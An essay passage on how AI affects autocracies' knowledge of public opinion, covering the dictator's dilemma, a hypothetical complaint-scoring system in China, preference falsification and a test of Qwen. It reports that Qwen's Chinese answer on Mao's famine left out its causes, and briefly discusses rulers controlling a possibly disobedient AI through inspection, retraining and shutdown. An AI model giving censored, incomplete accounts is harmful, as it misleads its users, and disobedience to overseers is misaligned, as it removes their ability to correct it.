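Wintrobe also named the "dictator's dilemma", a problem that all dictators have. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so repression that protects him from his opponents also prevents him from learning how many he has. Democratic leaders learn about opposition from elections, newspapers and open protests, while a dictator has to rely on spies, surveys and officials who want promotion.

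*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI will often make it harder for autocracies to know what their people think, even though it can estimate opinions without asking for them. People harmed by a biased algorithm in an autocracy stay quiet, so the error stays hidden, whereas in a democracy they complain. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes the paper's conclusion that AI can undermine autocratic regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

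Suppose Beijing trained a system to identify well-governed counties by counting complaints. A county leader who frightened residents into silence would get an excellent score and be promoted. Other counties would copy his methods, and complaints would fall across the country. The next version of the system, trained on the new data, would link intimidation with contentment. The leaders in Beijing would then have precise but misleading figures on how content people are, even though nobody had falsified the data.

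This argument dates from just before ChatGPT and applies best to systems that find patterns in whatever data they receive. A much more capable AI could notice that the residents of the quiet county were withdrawing their savings and moving away. The dilemma would then be less severe, and the figures that county officials invent would matter less. Weber argues that the Party's leaders already feel better informed because camera footage isn't distorted by officials seeking promotion.

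AI wouldn't eliminate the Party's information problem, for two reasons. First, people may feign loyalty while hiding their grievances, which Timur Kuran, an economist cited by Anastasopoulos and Lian, calls preference falsification. Whether such people rebel depends on what they believe others will do, and they may not know themselves until a revolt begins. Even AI that read every private message would be predicting a decision that nobody had yet made. Second, better information helps only if leaders want the truth. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a mathematical model of autocracy, shows how a ruler who represses his opponents has more to lose if he falls, so he comes to value loyalty above competence and makes worse decisions.

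AI could in principle be both loyal and competent, but a leader's staff would decide how to train it, and they might consider it disloyal if it contradicted him. When Ryan and colleagues tested the Chinese model Qwen, its answer in Chinese about the famine under Mao left out the policies that caused it. Chinese rules allow a ministry to use a less censored model internally, but it is hard to imagine an official showing Xi an answer that blames him.

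*Algorithmic A-Legality* also points out that no state can threaten a disobedient AI with prison. It concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, but this depends on those states failing to control AI by other means. Rulers who could reliably inspect, retrain and switch off a model wouldn't need threats. Without that control, they would be handing policing to a system whose loyalty they couldn't test, and keeping human officers would be safer.

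Leaders who deceive themselves can still rule harshly. They might arrest the wrong people, trust the wrong deputies or continue a disastrous policy for years. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how Beijing enforced its pandemic lockdowns for nearly three years, then abandoned most of them in December 2022, weeks after the blank-paper protests. The economy was suffering too, but the leaders learned something from the protests that they had apparently not learned from their own systems. With a decisive AI capability, the Party might have prevented those protests, and the lockdowns could have gone on longer.
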